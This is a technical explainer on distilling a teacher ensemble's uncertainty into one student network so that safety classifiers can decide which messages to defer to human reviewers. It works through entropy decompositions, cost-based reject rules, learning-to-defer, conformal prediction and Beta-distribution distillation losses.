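# Distilling ensemble uncertainty into a single network to decide when safety classifiers defer to human review

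## Safety classifiers, ensembles and two kinds of uncertainty

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that scores content, or requests to an AI system, for harm or misuse. Online platforms run these models on posts and comments, and AI companies run them on users' messages and on a chatbot's answers before it sends them. Most scores trigger an automatic action, such as leaving a post up or refusing a request. For some cases, the operator would rather have a person decide. Passing a case to a human reviewer instead of acting on the classifier's output is called deferral.

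Deferral helps only if the system picks the right cases, so it needs an estimate of how reliable each score is. An ensemble, a group of neural networks trained separately for the same task, can provide one. If the networks give very different answers to the same input, they cannot all be right. Running the whole ensemble on every message takes several times as much computation as running one network, so researchers train another network, the student, to reproduce the predictions of the original group, called the teacher ensemble. In more ambitious versions, the student also learns to reproduce the disagreement among the teacher's networks.

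### What a single score contains

Many recent safety classifiers for chatbots are themselves large language models, usually called guard models. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes prompt classification, in which the guard model reads only the user's text, from response classification, in which it also reads the chatbot's reply. Most guard models first label the text safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, then name a category of harm.

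A safety classifier built on a language model computes its harm score from logits, the raw numbers the model assigns to every word it might produce next. The software takes the logits of the two label words, say "safe" and "unsafe", ignores the others, and rescales the pair into probabilities that add up to 1. A harm score of 0.93 means that "unsafe" received a probability of 0.93. The procedure allows no third answer, so a message in a cipher, or in a dialect absent from the training data, still gets two probabilities that add up to 1, just as a familiar message does.

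People cannot check all of these verdicts. If a service handles ten million messages a day and a reviewer needs thirty seconds for each, checking them all would take about 83,000 hours a day, or more than ten thousand people working eight-hour shifts. In a live chat, human review also keeps the user waiting. The operator therefore has a review budget, which is the share of all cases that human reviewers can handle, and the classifier decides the rest alone.

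A safety classifier can be wrong even when its score is close to 0 or 1. Training pushes a network to put high probability on the correct labels of its training examples, but the training objective doesn't determine what the network should output far from those examples. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, note that a standard network yields probabilities but no information about how confident one should be in them. In their weather example, a forecaster may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may offer 20% as a best guess from little data, and the percentage alone does not show which is the case. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, point out that a model with 95% confidence in an incorrect class may go unquestioned, whereas a report of high uncertainty gives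 a person the chance to step in. If a system sends only middling scores to reviewers, none of them will see a threat that the classifier scores as harmless, at 0.02.

Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, is the standard test of whether a classifier's scores can be read as probabilities. Of the messages that a calibrated classifier gives a harm score of 0.8, about 80% are harmful. To measure calibration on a finite sample, analysts usually compute the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Liu and colleagues report that existing guard models tend to be overconfident by this measure. But good calibration alone would not solve the deferral problem, because it is a property of averages. If 1% of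 traffic is harmful, a classifier that gives every message a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which messages a person should read.

### Building a teacher ensemble

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes the method that is still the reference point. It trains several networks of the same design on the same data, each with its own random starting weights and shuffled order of examples. The recommended default is five networks. The ensemble's prediction is the plain average of their probabilities. The method works because training can end in many different networks of similar quality, and different starts lead to different ones. The labels constrain these networks to give similar outputs on inputs like the training data, but their outputs can differ on other inputs.

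Bagging, an older way to make ensemble members differ, trains each member on N examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the original N. The chance that a given example appears at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, which approaches 1 − 1/e for large N, so each member sees only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues preferred to train every member on the full training set from a different random start, arguing that deep networks usually do better with more data and that random starts already make the members differ. The choice is less clear for a safety classifier than for a classifier of common objects in photographs, because a rare category of harm may have only a few dozen labelled examples. Withholding more than a third of them from each member is a real loss, but it also makes the members differ on that category, where the evidence is thin.

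Neither method changes the labels, and networks that differ only in their random starts also train on the same examples. If the labellers systematically misjudged some kind of message, all five networks will learn the same mistake and agree on it.

Training five networks takes five times the computation of training one, which is why ensembles of deep networks typically stay at five to ten members, as Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) observe in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Training happens once, but every message must pass through all five models. Five guard models of eight billion parameters each have forty billion parameters in total, which take up about 80 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. Running them in parallel saves time but no computation. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the gold standard for the quality of their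 uncertainty estimates and place them among the most computationally demanding methods. Distilling an ensemble into a single student network aims to keep that quality with less computation.

### Data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty

To interpret an ensemble's disagreement, it helps to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate them by asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but could look up the word in a dictionary, whereas no book would tell them how the coin will land.

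Data uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, comes from ambiguity or noise in the case itself. The message "you're dead tomorrow" may be a threat or may be about a football match, and a model should remain uncertain about it no matter how many isolated messages it was trained on. Knowledge uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, comes from a lack of relevant training data, as when a message uses a code word that never appeared in the training set. Out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind absent from the training data, are the extreme case. Distribution shift is a broader term for any difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use, even just a change in how often familiar kinds of message appear.

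To put numbers on this, the standard method uses entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For a two-class classifier that gives probability p to "harmful", the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. Now let an ensemble have M members with predictions p₁ to p_M, and let p̄ be their average. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the average, H(p̄). Data uncertainty is the average of the members' own entropies. Knowledge uncertainty is what remains:

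knowledge uncertainty = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ).

*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) uses this difference, which is called mutual information in information theory. Suppose we pick an ensemble member at random and draw a label according to its probabilities. The mutual information is how many bits of information the label gives, on average, about which member we picked. If all members make the same prediction, the label gives no information about the member, and knowledge uncertainty is zero. If half of them are certain of "harmful" and half are certain of "harmless", the label shows which half the member belongs to, and knowledge uncertainty is 1 bit, the maximum for two classes. Mutual information is never negative, because the entropy of the averaged prediction is never lower than the average entropy of the members' predictions.

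An ensemble of five classifiers might receive three messages. The first is an insult that may be banter between friends. The second uses coded slang that the training data barely covered. The third is a threat worded in a way that all five members have learned to treat as harmless.

| Message | Five members' harm probabilities | Average | Total (bits) | Data (bits) | Knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
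| Ambiguous insult | 0.45, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52, 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.997 | 0.003 |
| Coded slang | 0.05, 0.05, 0.50, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Overlooked threat | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |

For the insult, the members' entropies are 0.993, 0.999, 1, 0.999 and 0.993 bits, which average 0.997. Subtracting that from the total of 1 bit leaves about 0.003. For the coded slang, a prediction of 0.05 or 0.95 has an entropy of 0.286 bits, so the average is (4 × 0.286 + 1)/5 = 0.43, and 0.57 bits remain. Both messages have an average score of 0.50 and a total uncertainty of 1 bit, so the averaged score can't distinguish them. The difference is that all five predictions for the insult are close to 0.50, while four of the five for the slang are close to 0 or 1 and contradict each other.

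The overlooked threat has zero knowledge uncertainty even though every member is wrong, because the formula measures only disagreement among members. Malinin and colleagues describe wide disagreement on unfamiliar inputs as the behaviour one wants from an ensemble, but the formula does not guarantee it.

### How far the split holds

Wimmer and colleagues argue that mutual information is a poor measure of ignorance. Complete ignorance is commonly represented by predictions spread evenly over every value from 0 to 1, so one would expect a very large ensemble with that spread to receive the maximum score. It receives about 0.28 bits, while an ensemble split evenly between predictions of exactly 0 and exactly 1 receives 1 bit. A system that ranks cases by mutual information will therefore put those where members sharply contradict each other ahead of those where predictions are evenly spread,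 which may or may not be what a moderation team wants. Wimmer and colleagues also argue that the subtraction does not cleanly separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because the data-uncertainty term is an average over the predictions of imperfect members and is also distorted by what they don't know.

*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) also shows that when an ensemble has few members, some combinations of data and knowledge uncertainty are impossible, whatever the networks predict. If five members of a two-class classifier are all completely certain, they can only split five to none, four to one or three to two, so knowledge uncertainty must be 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits. The restriction applies wherever data uncertainty is at most log(2)/M, where M is the number of members. For five members, this limit is 0.2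 bits, and data uncertainty for both the insult and the slang is safely above it.

Much of a moderation system's traffic is probably harmless and gets scores near zero, where knowledge uncertainty cannot be large. For two classes, Christensen and colleagues prove which arrangement of members' scores has the greatest disagreement for a given average. With five members and an average of 0.01, that arrangement is four members at exactly 0 and one at 0.05. Even then, knowledge uncertainty is only about 0.02 bits, less than half the data uncertainty of 0.06. A small value at such low scores is therefore partly a product of the formula, and comparing it directly with the 0.57 bits of the coded slang would be unfair.

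Which uncertainty counts as irreducible also depends on what the classifier is shown. The ambiguous insult may stop being ambiguous if the classifier sees the whole conversation instead of one message. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two overlapping classes that become separable when a feature is added, and Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is a modelling convention, not a property of the data. This seems tolerable for deferral, as long as nobody takes "data uncertainty" to mean that a human reviewer could do no better, since the reviewer may have the whole conversation on screen.

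Given these doubts, researchers mostly judge an uncertainty score by how well it ranks the cases it should flag above the rest. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Which cases count as positive depends on the test. To test detection of out-of-distribution inputs, Christensen and colleagues leave some classes out of training and count inputs from those classes as positives. Another test might count the classifier's mistakes as positives. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged, and a high value is not evidence that the scores are calibrated.

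### Distillation, and what an average loses

The idea of replacing an ensemble with one network predates interest in the ensemble's disagreement. Rich Caruana and his collaborators introduced it in 2006 as model compression. Ba and Caruana's *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* describes the method as passing unlabelled data through the large model, recording its scores, and training a compact model on those scores instead of the original labels. The compact model learns the large model's function, including its mistakes. The inputs used to record the scores are called the transfer set. They need no human labels, so an operator with a lot of unlabelled traffic has plenty of candidates.

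Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) developed the approach in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and named it distillation. They call the teacher's probabilities soft targets, in contrast to the hard target of a label. A soft target of 0.60 for "harmful" shows that the message was a close call, which the label alone does not. With many classes, the small probabilities on wrong answers also carry information. In their example, an image of a BMW has only a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but that is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

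When the teacher's probabilities lie very close to 0 or 1, these differences hardly affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore soften the probabilities by first dividing the logits by a number T, called the temperature. If the logits for "harmful" and "harmless" are 4 and 0, the probability of "harmful" is 0.98 at the usual temperature of 1 and 0.73 at a temperature of 4. The student trains on the softened probabilities at the same high temperature, but uses a temperature of 1 after training. Where true labels exist, they add a second, usually smaller, term to the training objective that rewards predicting those labels.

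With an ensemble as teacher, the soft target is the average of the members' predictions, and training a student on this average alone is called mean distillation. The student takes no more compute to run than any other network of its size. But its target is 0.50 for both the ambiguous insult and the coded slang. A student that learns its task perfectly will output 0.50 for both, and no later calculation can recover from that output how much the members disagreed, which was 0.003 bits for the insult and 0.57 bits for the slang.

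Training the student on all five predictions separately does not help if it outputs only a single probability q. The usual training loss for a target p, −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), is linear in p. Averaging it over the five targets therefore gives exactly the loss for their average, and the student gets the same gradient either way. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) reaches the corresponding conclusion from theory, that treating the ensemble as one averaged predictor removes the disagreement term. The remaining entropy would conventionally be read as data uncertainty, so the models' disagreement over the coded slang looks like ambiguity in the data.

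To distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, the student must output more than a single probability. Malinin and colleagues proposed distribution distillation, in which the student outputs the parameters of a distribution over probabilities, which lets it learn both the average and the spread of the ensemble members' predictions.

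## What a deferral rule needs from an uncertainty estimate

A student network that reproduces the ensemble's spread has more to learn than one that reproduces only the average. The extra effort is worthwhile only if the spread changes which messages go to a reviewer. Decision theory gives a way to check this. The operator assigns a loss to each kind of mistake and to a reviewer's time, calculates the expected loss of each action on a message, and has the system take the action with the lowest.

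### The cost rule

The approach comes from early research on character recognition. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, where a rejection means the machine declines to name the character. His later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), described the optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the error and rejection rates.

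In moderation, let p be the probability that a message is harmful, given what the classifier can see. Letting the message through costs C_miss if it is harmful, so the expected cost is C_miss × p. Blocking it costs C_block if it is harmless, which gives an expected cost of C_block × (1 − p). Deferring costs C_review for the reviewer's time, plus the expected cost of the reviewer's own mistakes. Without a reviewer, the system would take the cheaper of the first two actions. It should therefore defer when

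min(C_miss p, C_block (1 − p)) > C_review + expected cost of reviewer error.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state the general version for any number of classes and any table of error penalties: reject when even the best prediction has an expected loss above the penalty for rejecting. More recent work on deferral to people or larger models also counts the expert's mistakes. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), the penalty for consulting an expert is a known fee plus the expert's prediction loss, and the optimal rule picks the expert with the lowest expected total.

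Suppose a missed threat has a loss of 20, a wrong block has a loss of 1, a review has a loss of 0.5, and the reviewer never makes a mistake. If a message has probability p of being a threat, the expected loss is 20p for letting it through and 1 − p for blocking it. These are equal at p = 1/21, or about 0.048, so a system without reviewers would block everything above that point. A system with reviewers defers when both expected losses are greater than 0.5, which happens when p is between 0.025 and 0.5.

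| p | Let through (20p) | Block (1 − p) | Review | Cheapest action | Saved by review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.50 | Let through | none |
| 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.50 | Review | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | Review | 0.45 |
| 0.20 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Review | 0.30 |
| 0.45 | 9.00 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Review | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 12.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Block | none |

Ranking these messages by how close p is to 0.5 would put the one at 0.45 first, where review saves almost nothing, and the one at 0.60 second, where review loses money. The message at 0.05, where review saves most, would come fourth. Ranking by total uncertainty gives the same order, because entropy also peaks at 0.5. This order is correct only when the two mistakes cost the same. For equal costs, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes Chow's rule as a band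 from c to 1 − c, where c is the cost of rejecting (here, deferring to review) and an error costs 1. With c = 0.2, the system defers when p is between 0.2 and 0.8.

Reviewers' mistakes narrow the band. If they overlook 10% of harmful messages and wrongly block 5% of harmless ones, their mistakes add an expected cost of 20 × 0.10 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p), or 0.05 + 1.95p. The band shrinks to between about 0.03 and 0.15. Most of the narrowing is at the upper end. At p = 0.3, blocking the message costs 0.70, while sending it to a reviewer costs about 1.14, including the cost of the review itself.

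### Why the average can be enough

With a faultless reviewer, the rule depends only on p and three fixed costs. If the ensemble members' predictions of p are treated as equally plausible, their disagreement doesn't affect the decision; only their average does. If member m is right, letting the message through has an expected cost of 20pₘ. Because this cost is linear in p, its average over the members is 20 times their average prediction. Blocking works the same way. The system has to choose one action without knowing which member is right, so it needs only these average costs.

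The ambiguous insult and the coded slang from the previous section both had an average prediction of 0.50. For either message, the expected loss is 10 for letting it through and 0.50 for blocking or reviewing it, so both are on the upper edge of the band. However, the ensemble's members disagree sharply only about the slang. If the reviewer made no errors and the operator trusted the average, the operator would need only a well-calibrated student trained by mean distillation.

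### When the spread changes the decision

A deferral rule that relies only on the average score can go wrong even when the scores are calibrated, because messages with the same score can differ in how likely they are to be harmful. Suppose a student gives 1,000 messages a score of 0.02 and 20 of them are harmful, so the score is calibrated. The teacher ensemble's members agreed closely on 900 of the messages, of which 9 are harmful, and disagreed on the other 100, of which 11 are harmful. Using the score alone, the system lets all 1,000 through, because the expected cost of passing each one (20 × 0.02 = 0.4) is less than the 0.5 cost of a review. The 20 missed messages cost 400. A system that also used the ensemble's spread would put p at 0.11 for the 100 disputed messages and send them to review at a cost of 50. It would still miss the 9 harmful messages among the rest, at a cost of 180,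 for a total of 230 instead of 400.

The decision here still depends on a single probability, and the spread helps by improving the estimate of it. An operator with enough labelled messages could train a small model to correct the estimate using both the average and the spread. For unfamiliar inputs, there may be no such labels. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta et al., 2023) names distribution shift as one of the conditions under which deferral by a model's own confidence can fail. In that case, a high disagreement score suggests that p is unreliable but doesn't show whether it is too high or too low. The score doesn't help with the overlooked threat, where all five members agreed on 0.02.

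Disagreement might also indicate where a person would do better than the model. Jitkrittum and colleagues study cascades, in which a small model handles the easy inputs and passes the rest to a larger one, but the mathematics also applies when the second decision-maker is a human reviewer. When all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule is to defer if the second decision-maker's chance of being right exceeds the first one's by more than the cost of deferring. The first model's confidence is enough to decide this if the second decision-maker is equally reliable on every input. Confidence alone can lead to poor deferral decisions if the second decision-maker is a specialist, good on some inputs and poor on others, or if some inputs have random labels. On inputs with random labels, neither decision-maker does better than chance, and the first model's low confidence causes the system to defer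 without any gain in accuracy.

Some moderation cases resemble these random labels. Suppose an ambiguous insult and a message in coded slang both have p = 0.3, so blocking either has an expected loss of 0.70. A reviewer who knows the slang judges that message without error, so reviewing it has an expected loss of 0.50. If the same reviewer misses even 5% of harmful messages among ambiguous insults, the expected loss from reviewing the insult rises to 0.50 + 20 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.80, and blocking it is better. The ensemble's average score is the same for both messages, but its members would disagree more about the slang message, which is the one that should go to review.

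The strength of this argument depends on what counts as a reviewer error. If the platform's policy treats the reviewer's verdict as correct by definition, the reviewer can't be wrong, even on the insult, and the argument for the spread is much weaker. If the standard is the verdict of a panel or a later appeal, single reviewers will often be wrong on ambiguous cases. The ensemble also contains no information about the reviewers. A reviewer who has never seen the slang is no better placed than the networks to judge it, while one who can read the whole conversation may find the insult easy to classify. Disagreement among the networks is at best a proxy for the reviewer's advantage over the classifier, which an operator with records of past reviews could estimate directly.

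The remaining argument for the spread is that it could help improve the next version of the classifier. A reviewer's decision is also a training label, and a few labels on a new code word may improve the classifier more than many on ambiguous insults. An operator could therefore reserve part of the review budget for messages with high knowledge uncertainty, even those the cost rule would not defer, because that rule is based only on the message at hand. Deferral also determines which messages get labels. In the setting of *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the system learns its deferral policy from human feedback that arrives late and only on the cases it deferred. It would get no feedback on messages such as the overlooked threat, so reviewing some randomly chosen messages seems necessary whatever score the system uses.

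### Fixed thresholds and fixed budgets

The cost rule fixes the threshold, so the workload varies. If 2% of ten million daily messages fall inside the band, reviewers receive 200,000 cases. At thirty seconds each, those cases take about 208 people a full eight-hour shift. If a news event doubles the share, the operator needs another 208 reviewers that day and can't hire them in time.

With a fixed review budget, the system instead ranks messages by expected cost and defers from the top until the budget is full. *MOBA* (2019), a paper on two-class problems with unequal costs, notes that limiting abstentions removes the need to price them, so only the costs of the two mistakes are required. This helps because the cost of a wrong decision and the cost of a reviewer's minute are hard to express in the same unit. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, every deferral rate corresponds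 to some cost of deferral that would produce the same rule. In the running example, a budget too small for the whole band from 0.025 to 0.5 acts like a rise in the price of review. A price of 0.8, for instance, narrows the band to between 0.04 and 0.2.

Even with a fixed review budget, the student's probabilities need to be accurate near the point where expected loss peaks. Franc and colleagues prove that fixing the penalty for rejection, the error rate or the share of automated cases leads to the same kind of strategy, which is a cut-off on expected loss with a random choice among cases exactly at the cut-off. Any score that ranks cases by expected loss is therefore enough. But when the two kinds of error carry unequal losses, ranking cases by p gives a different order, because expected loss rises until p = 0.048 and then falls. Halving every harm score leaves the AUROC unchanged, but a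 message with a true probability of 0.04 then scores 0.02 and drops below the old threshold, while one at 0.6, which the system should block, scores 0.3 and joins the review queue.

With live traffic, the system cannot rank a day's messages before they arrive, so it has to set the cut-off from recent traffic and adjust it during the day. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* treats the penalty for deferring as dependent on the current state of the system, because review capacity is limited. A case worth reviewing when the queue is empty may not be worth the delay when it is full. The reviewer's accuracy can also change. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models human performance as a function of cumulative workload, gives the deferral model that workload as an input, and sets lower and upper limits on the share of cases people handle.

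### Risk-coverage curves

Researchers use selective classification to compare uncertainty scores without settling on a threshold. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines a selective classifier as a function that predicts paired with a function that accepts or rejects the prediction. Coverage is the share of cases accepted, and selective risk is the average loss on those cases. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, selective risk is the error rate among automated decisions. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage.

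A classifier that makes 40 mistakes on 1,000 messages has an error rate of 4% at full coverage. If the uncertainty score puts 25 of those mistakes among the 100 most uncertain messages, deferring those 100 messages leaves 15 mistakes in 900, an error rate of 1.7% at 90% coverage. Deferring 100 messages at random would remove about 4 mistakes and leave the error rate at about 4%. A perfect uncertainty score would reach zero errors at 96% coverage by deferring only the 40 mistakes.

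*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to use the curve. An operator can fix a maximum error rate and automate as many cases as possible, or fix a minimum coverage and make the error rate as low as possible. A review budget of 10% means a minimum coverage of 90%. To keep the error rate below a maximum, *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* gives a method for choosing the threshold on a labelled sample so that the limit holds with a chosen probability.

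Papers often summarize the risk-coverage curve by the area under it, which Franc and colleagues interpret as the expected selective risk when the target coverage is drawn at random between 0 and 1. This area is a poor measure for moderation because if people can review 1% of messages, only coverage from 99% to 100% matters, and two scores with the same area may differ greatly in that range. The loss should also weight misses and wrong blocks by how much harm each does. Otherwise, if 1% of messages are harmful, a classifier that labels everything harmless has an error rate of only 1% at full coverage, even though it misses every harmful message. Selective risk also leaves out what happens to deferred cases, which measures of the joint accuracy of model and reviewers include.

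### Learning to defer

The cost rule works with a finished classifier, whereas learning to defer usually trains the classifier and the deferral rule together, on examples that include both a reviewer's decision and the correct label. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, start from a loss that counts the classifier's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the expert's mistakes on the rest. If the cost of the expert's time is ignored, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best guess.

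Training needs a smooth substitute for this loss, because counting mistakes gives no gradient. Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" as an extra output, so a safety classifier would have three outputs with probabilities that add up to 1. For each training example, the loss rewards probability on the correct label. If the reviewer was right on that example, it also rewards probability on "defer". If a message is harmful with probability 0.7 and the reviewer judges such messages correctly 90% of the time, the outputs that minimise the loss are in the proportions 0.7 to 0.3 to 0.9, or about 0.37 for "harmful", 0.16 for "harmless" and 0.47 for "defer". The system defers because "defer" has the highest probability, which agrees with the optimal rule.

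A network of limited size benefits from joint training because it need not do well on cases that the expert will handle. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on artificial data with two groups and an expert who was skilled on one of them, using linear models too simple to fit both. Their baseline trained one model to predict the label and another to predict whether the expert would be correct, then compared the two models' confidence. Over 200 trials, joint training at its best setting beat this baseline by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Joint training barely helped on 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, with a simulated reviewer whose accuracy depended on the tweet's dialect. When the reviewer was less accurate on African-American English, system accuracy was 92.9% with joint training and 92.4% with the baseline. Deferral in the baseline system also widened the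 gap in false-positive rates between dialects, from 0.226 for the classifier alone to 0.449, even though the simulated reviewer in that test was equally accurate on both dialects.

The method's theoretical guarantee is consistency, meaning that the outputs that minimise the substitute loss give the same decisions as the optimal rule. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) notes that this holds when training can choose among all measurable functions, which is not possible with a real network. It therefore also considers a guarantee for a limited class of models, but that guarantee applies only when some classifier and deferral rule in the class together make no errors. In content moderation, ambiguous messages probably rule this out.

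Consistent methods can also train badly. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) traces a range of failures in systems with several experts to scoring classes and experts in one shared list. When the loss above is extended to eight experts, an example that six of them get right has seven times the weight it would have in ordinary training, so training concentrates on easy cases where everyone agrees. With another consistent method, the classifier's own accuracy on a set of small photographs fell from 83% to 68% as the number of near-duplicate experts grew from 8 to 32, while a classifier trained alone stayed at about 91%. The paper's remedy is to estimate the class probabilities and each expert's chance of being right with separate outputs, then compare them. The cost rule uses these same quantities.

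All these methods need recorded reviewer decisions on labelled examples. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reports that good deferral rules can be trained with substantially fewer expert queries, but some are still necessary. Montreuil and colleagues also list the assumption that every expert stays available as one of the approach's limits. A moderation team with high turnover would have to keep checking whether a rule trained on last year's reviewers still suits its current reviewers.

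### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's outputs into a set of plausible labels, and the system can defer whenever the set does not contain exactly one label. It requires a calibration set of labelled messages that the classifier was not trained on. One common version gives each of these messages a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label. For a permitted miss rate α of 5%, the threshold is roughly the 95th percentile of these scores. The set for a new message contains every label that would score at or below the threshold if it were the correct one.

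If the threshold is 0.7, a label needs a probability of at least 0.3 to be included. A message with p = 0.9 gets the set {harmful}, and the system blocks it. A message with p = 0.4 gets both labels and goes to a reviewer. The set is guaranteed to contain the correct label with probability at least 1 − α for any classifier, even a badly calibrated one.

That guarantee is weaker for deferral than it sounds. With two classes, this version always defers in a band centred on 0.5, which the cost example showed to be wrong when misses are much worse than false alarms. The guarantee is also an average over all messages, so if 1% are harmful, a system could leave "harmful" out of every set and still be right 99% of the time. Computing a separate threshold for each class addresses this but requires many harmful calibration examples. Finally, α does not bound the error rate among automated decisions,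 because sets with both labels are never wrong. If α is 5% and 20% of messages get both labels, all the permitted errors may fall among the 80% that get one label, for an error rate of 6.25%.

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) also uses the prediction sets to choose among experts. When a set contains several labels, the case goes to the person who has been most accurate at telling those labels apart. On photographs of ten kinds of object, the method came within 0.3 percentage points of the best learned deferral system on average, with 1,500 labels per expert instead of 50,000. It deferred between 49% and 64% of the images, while the learned systems deferred all of them. On images of skin lesions with simulated experts, it deferred about a third. These are far more cases than moderation teams can review, and Bary and colleagues chose α by trying out values for the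 best accuracy, so the results are little evidence of how well conformal deferral works when people can see only 1% of cases.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that calibration messages and new ones could swap places without changing any probabilities, as with random draws from the same traffic. A code word that spreads after the operator collects the calibration set breaks this assumption. The share of correct sets can then fall below 95% without any sign in the sets. Recalibrating on recent messages can restore the guarantee for the new traffic, but somebody first has to label those messages, including a sample of those the system would have handled alone.

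## How one network is trained to reproduce an ensemble's disagreement

A deferral rule can use the spread of an ensemble's predictions only if the student network outputs that spread. This depends mostly on the student's training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Mean distillation and distribution distillation can start from the same teacher ensemble and almost the same student network, but they train the student to predict different things.

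### The loss for the average

For one message, let p̄ be the average of the members' harm probabilities and q the student's harm probability. Mean distillation minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL divergence), which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL = p̄ ln(p̄/q) + (1 − p̄) ln((1 − p̄)/(1 − q)).

The loss is zero when q equals p̄ and positive otherwise. For the coded slang in the earlier example, the members' average prediction is 0.50, so a student that predicts 0.80 has a loss of 0.22 and one that predicts 0.50 has a loss of zero. Training minimises the average loss over the transfer set. The loss depends on the members' predictions only through p̄, so the student learns nothing about their disagreement.

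### The loss for the spread

Malinin and colleagues treat each ensemble member's harm probability for a message as a draw from an unknown distribution over probabilities, and they train the student to predict that distribution. They consider only Dirichlet distributions, which are probability distributions over sets of class probabilities. With two classes, the Dirichlet is the Beta distribution, which describes a single number p between 0 and 1.

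A Beta distribution has two positive parameters, here α for "harmful" and β for "harmless". Its density at p is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α + β). If the concentration, c = α + β, is large, the distribution has a narrow peak around the mean, which fits ensemble members whose predictions are close together. If both parameters are 1, every p is equally likely. If both are below 1, the density is highest near 0 and 1, which fits members whose predictions conflict.

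To begin training, the operator runs every member of the ensemble on each input in the transfer set and stores all the predictions. With five members and two classes, this means storing five numbers per message. The ensemble is no longer needed after this step.

The student has two outputs, z₁ and z₂, whose exponentials are the positive parameters α = e^z₁ and β = e^z₂. An ordinary two-class classifier also produces two logits, but only their difference affects its probabilities, so adding 3 to both leaves its prediction unchanged. In the distribution student, adding 3 to both leaves the mean unchanged but multiplies the concentration by about 20. The student therefore represents the disagreement with a quantity that doesn't affect an ordinary classifier's predictions, and it takes no more computation to run than that classifier.

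The training loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is low when the student's distribution gives high density to the members' actual predictions. For one message and M members it is

L = ln Γ(α) + ln Γ(β) − ln Γ(α + β) − (1/M) Σ [(α − 1) ln pₘ + (β − 1) ln(1 − pₘ)].

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The three gamma terms keep the total probability at 1, so the student can't raise the density everywhere. The sum rewards the student for placing density where the members' predictions lie. For K classes, the formula has K parameters and K terms of each kind.

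In use, a single pass through the student gives α and β, and short formulas give everything else. The harm probability is α/c, and its entropy is the total uncertainty. Data uncertainty is the average entropy over the Beta distribution, which has an exact expression:

data uncertainty = ψ(c + 1) − (α/c) ψ(α + 1) − (β/c) ψ(β + 1).

Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of ln Γ. Dividing the result by ln 2 converts it to bits. Knowledge uncertainty is total uncertainty minus data uncertainty, as for the ensemble.

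### Fitting the two example messages

A quick way to see what the student should output is to choose the Beta distribution with the same mean and variance as the members' predictions. The variance of a Beta distribution is p̄(1 − p̄)/(c + 1), so a variance of v among the members implies

c = p̄(1 − p̄)/v − 1.

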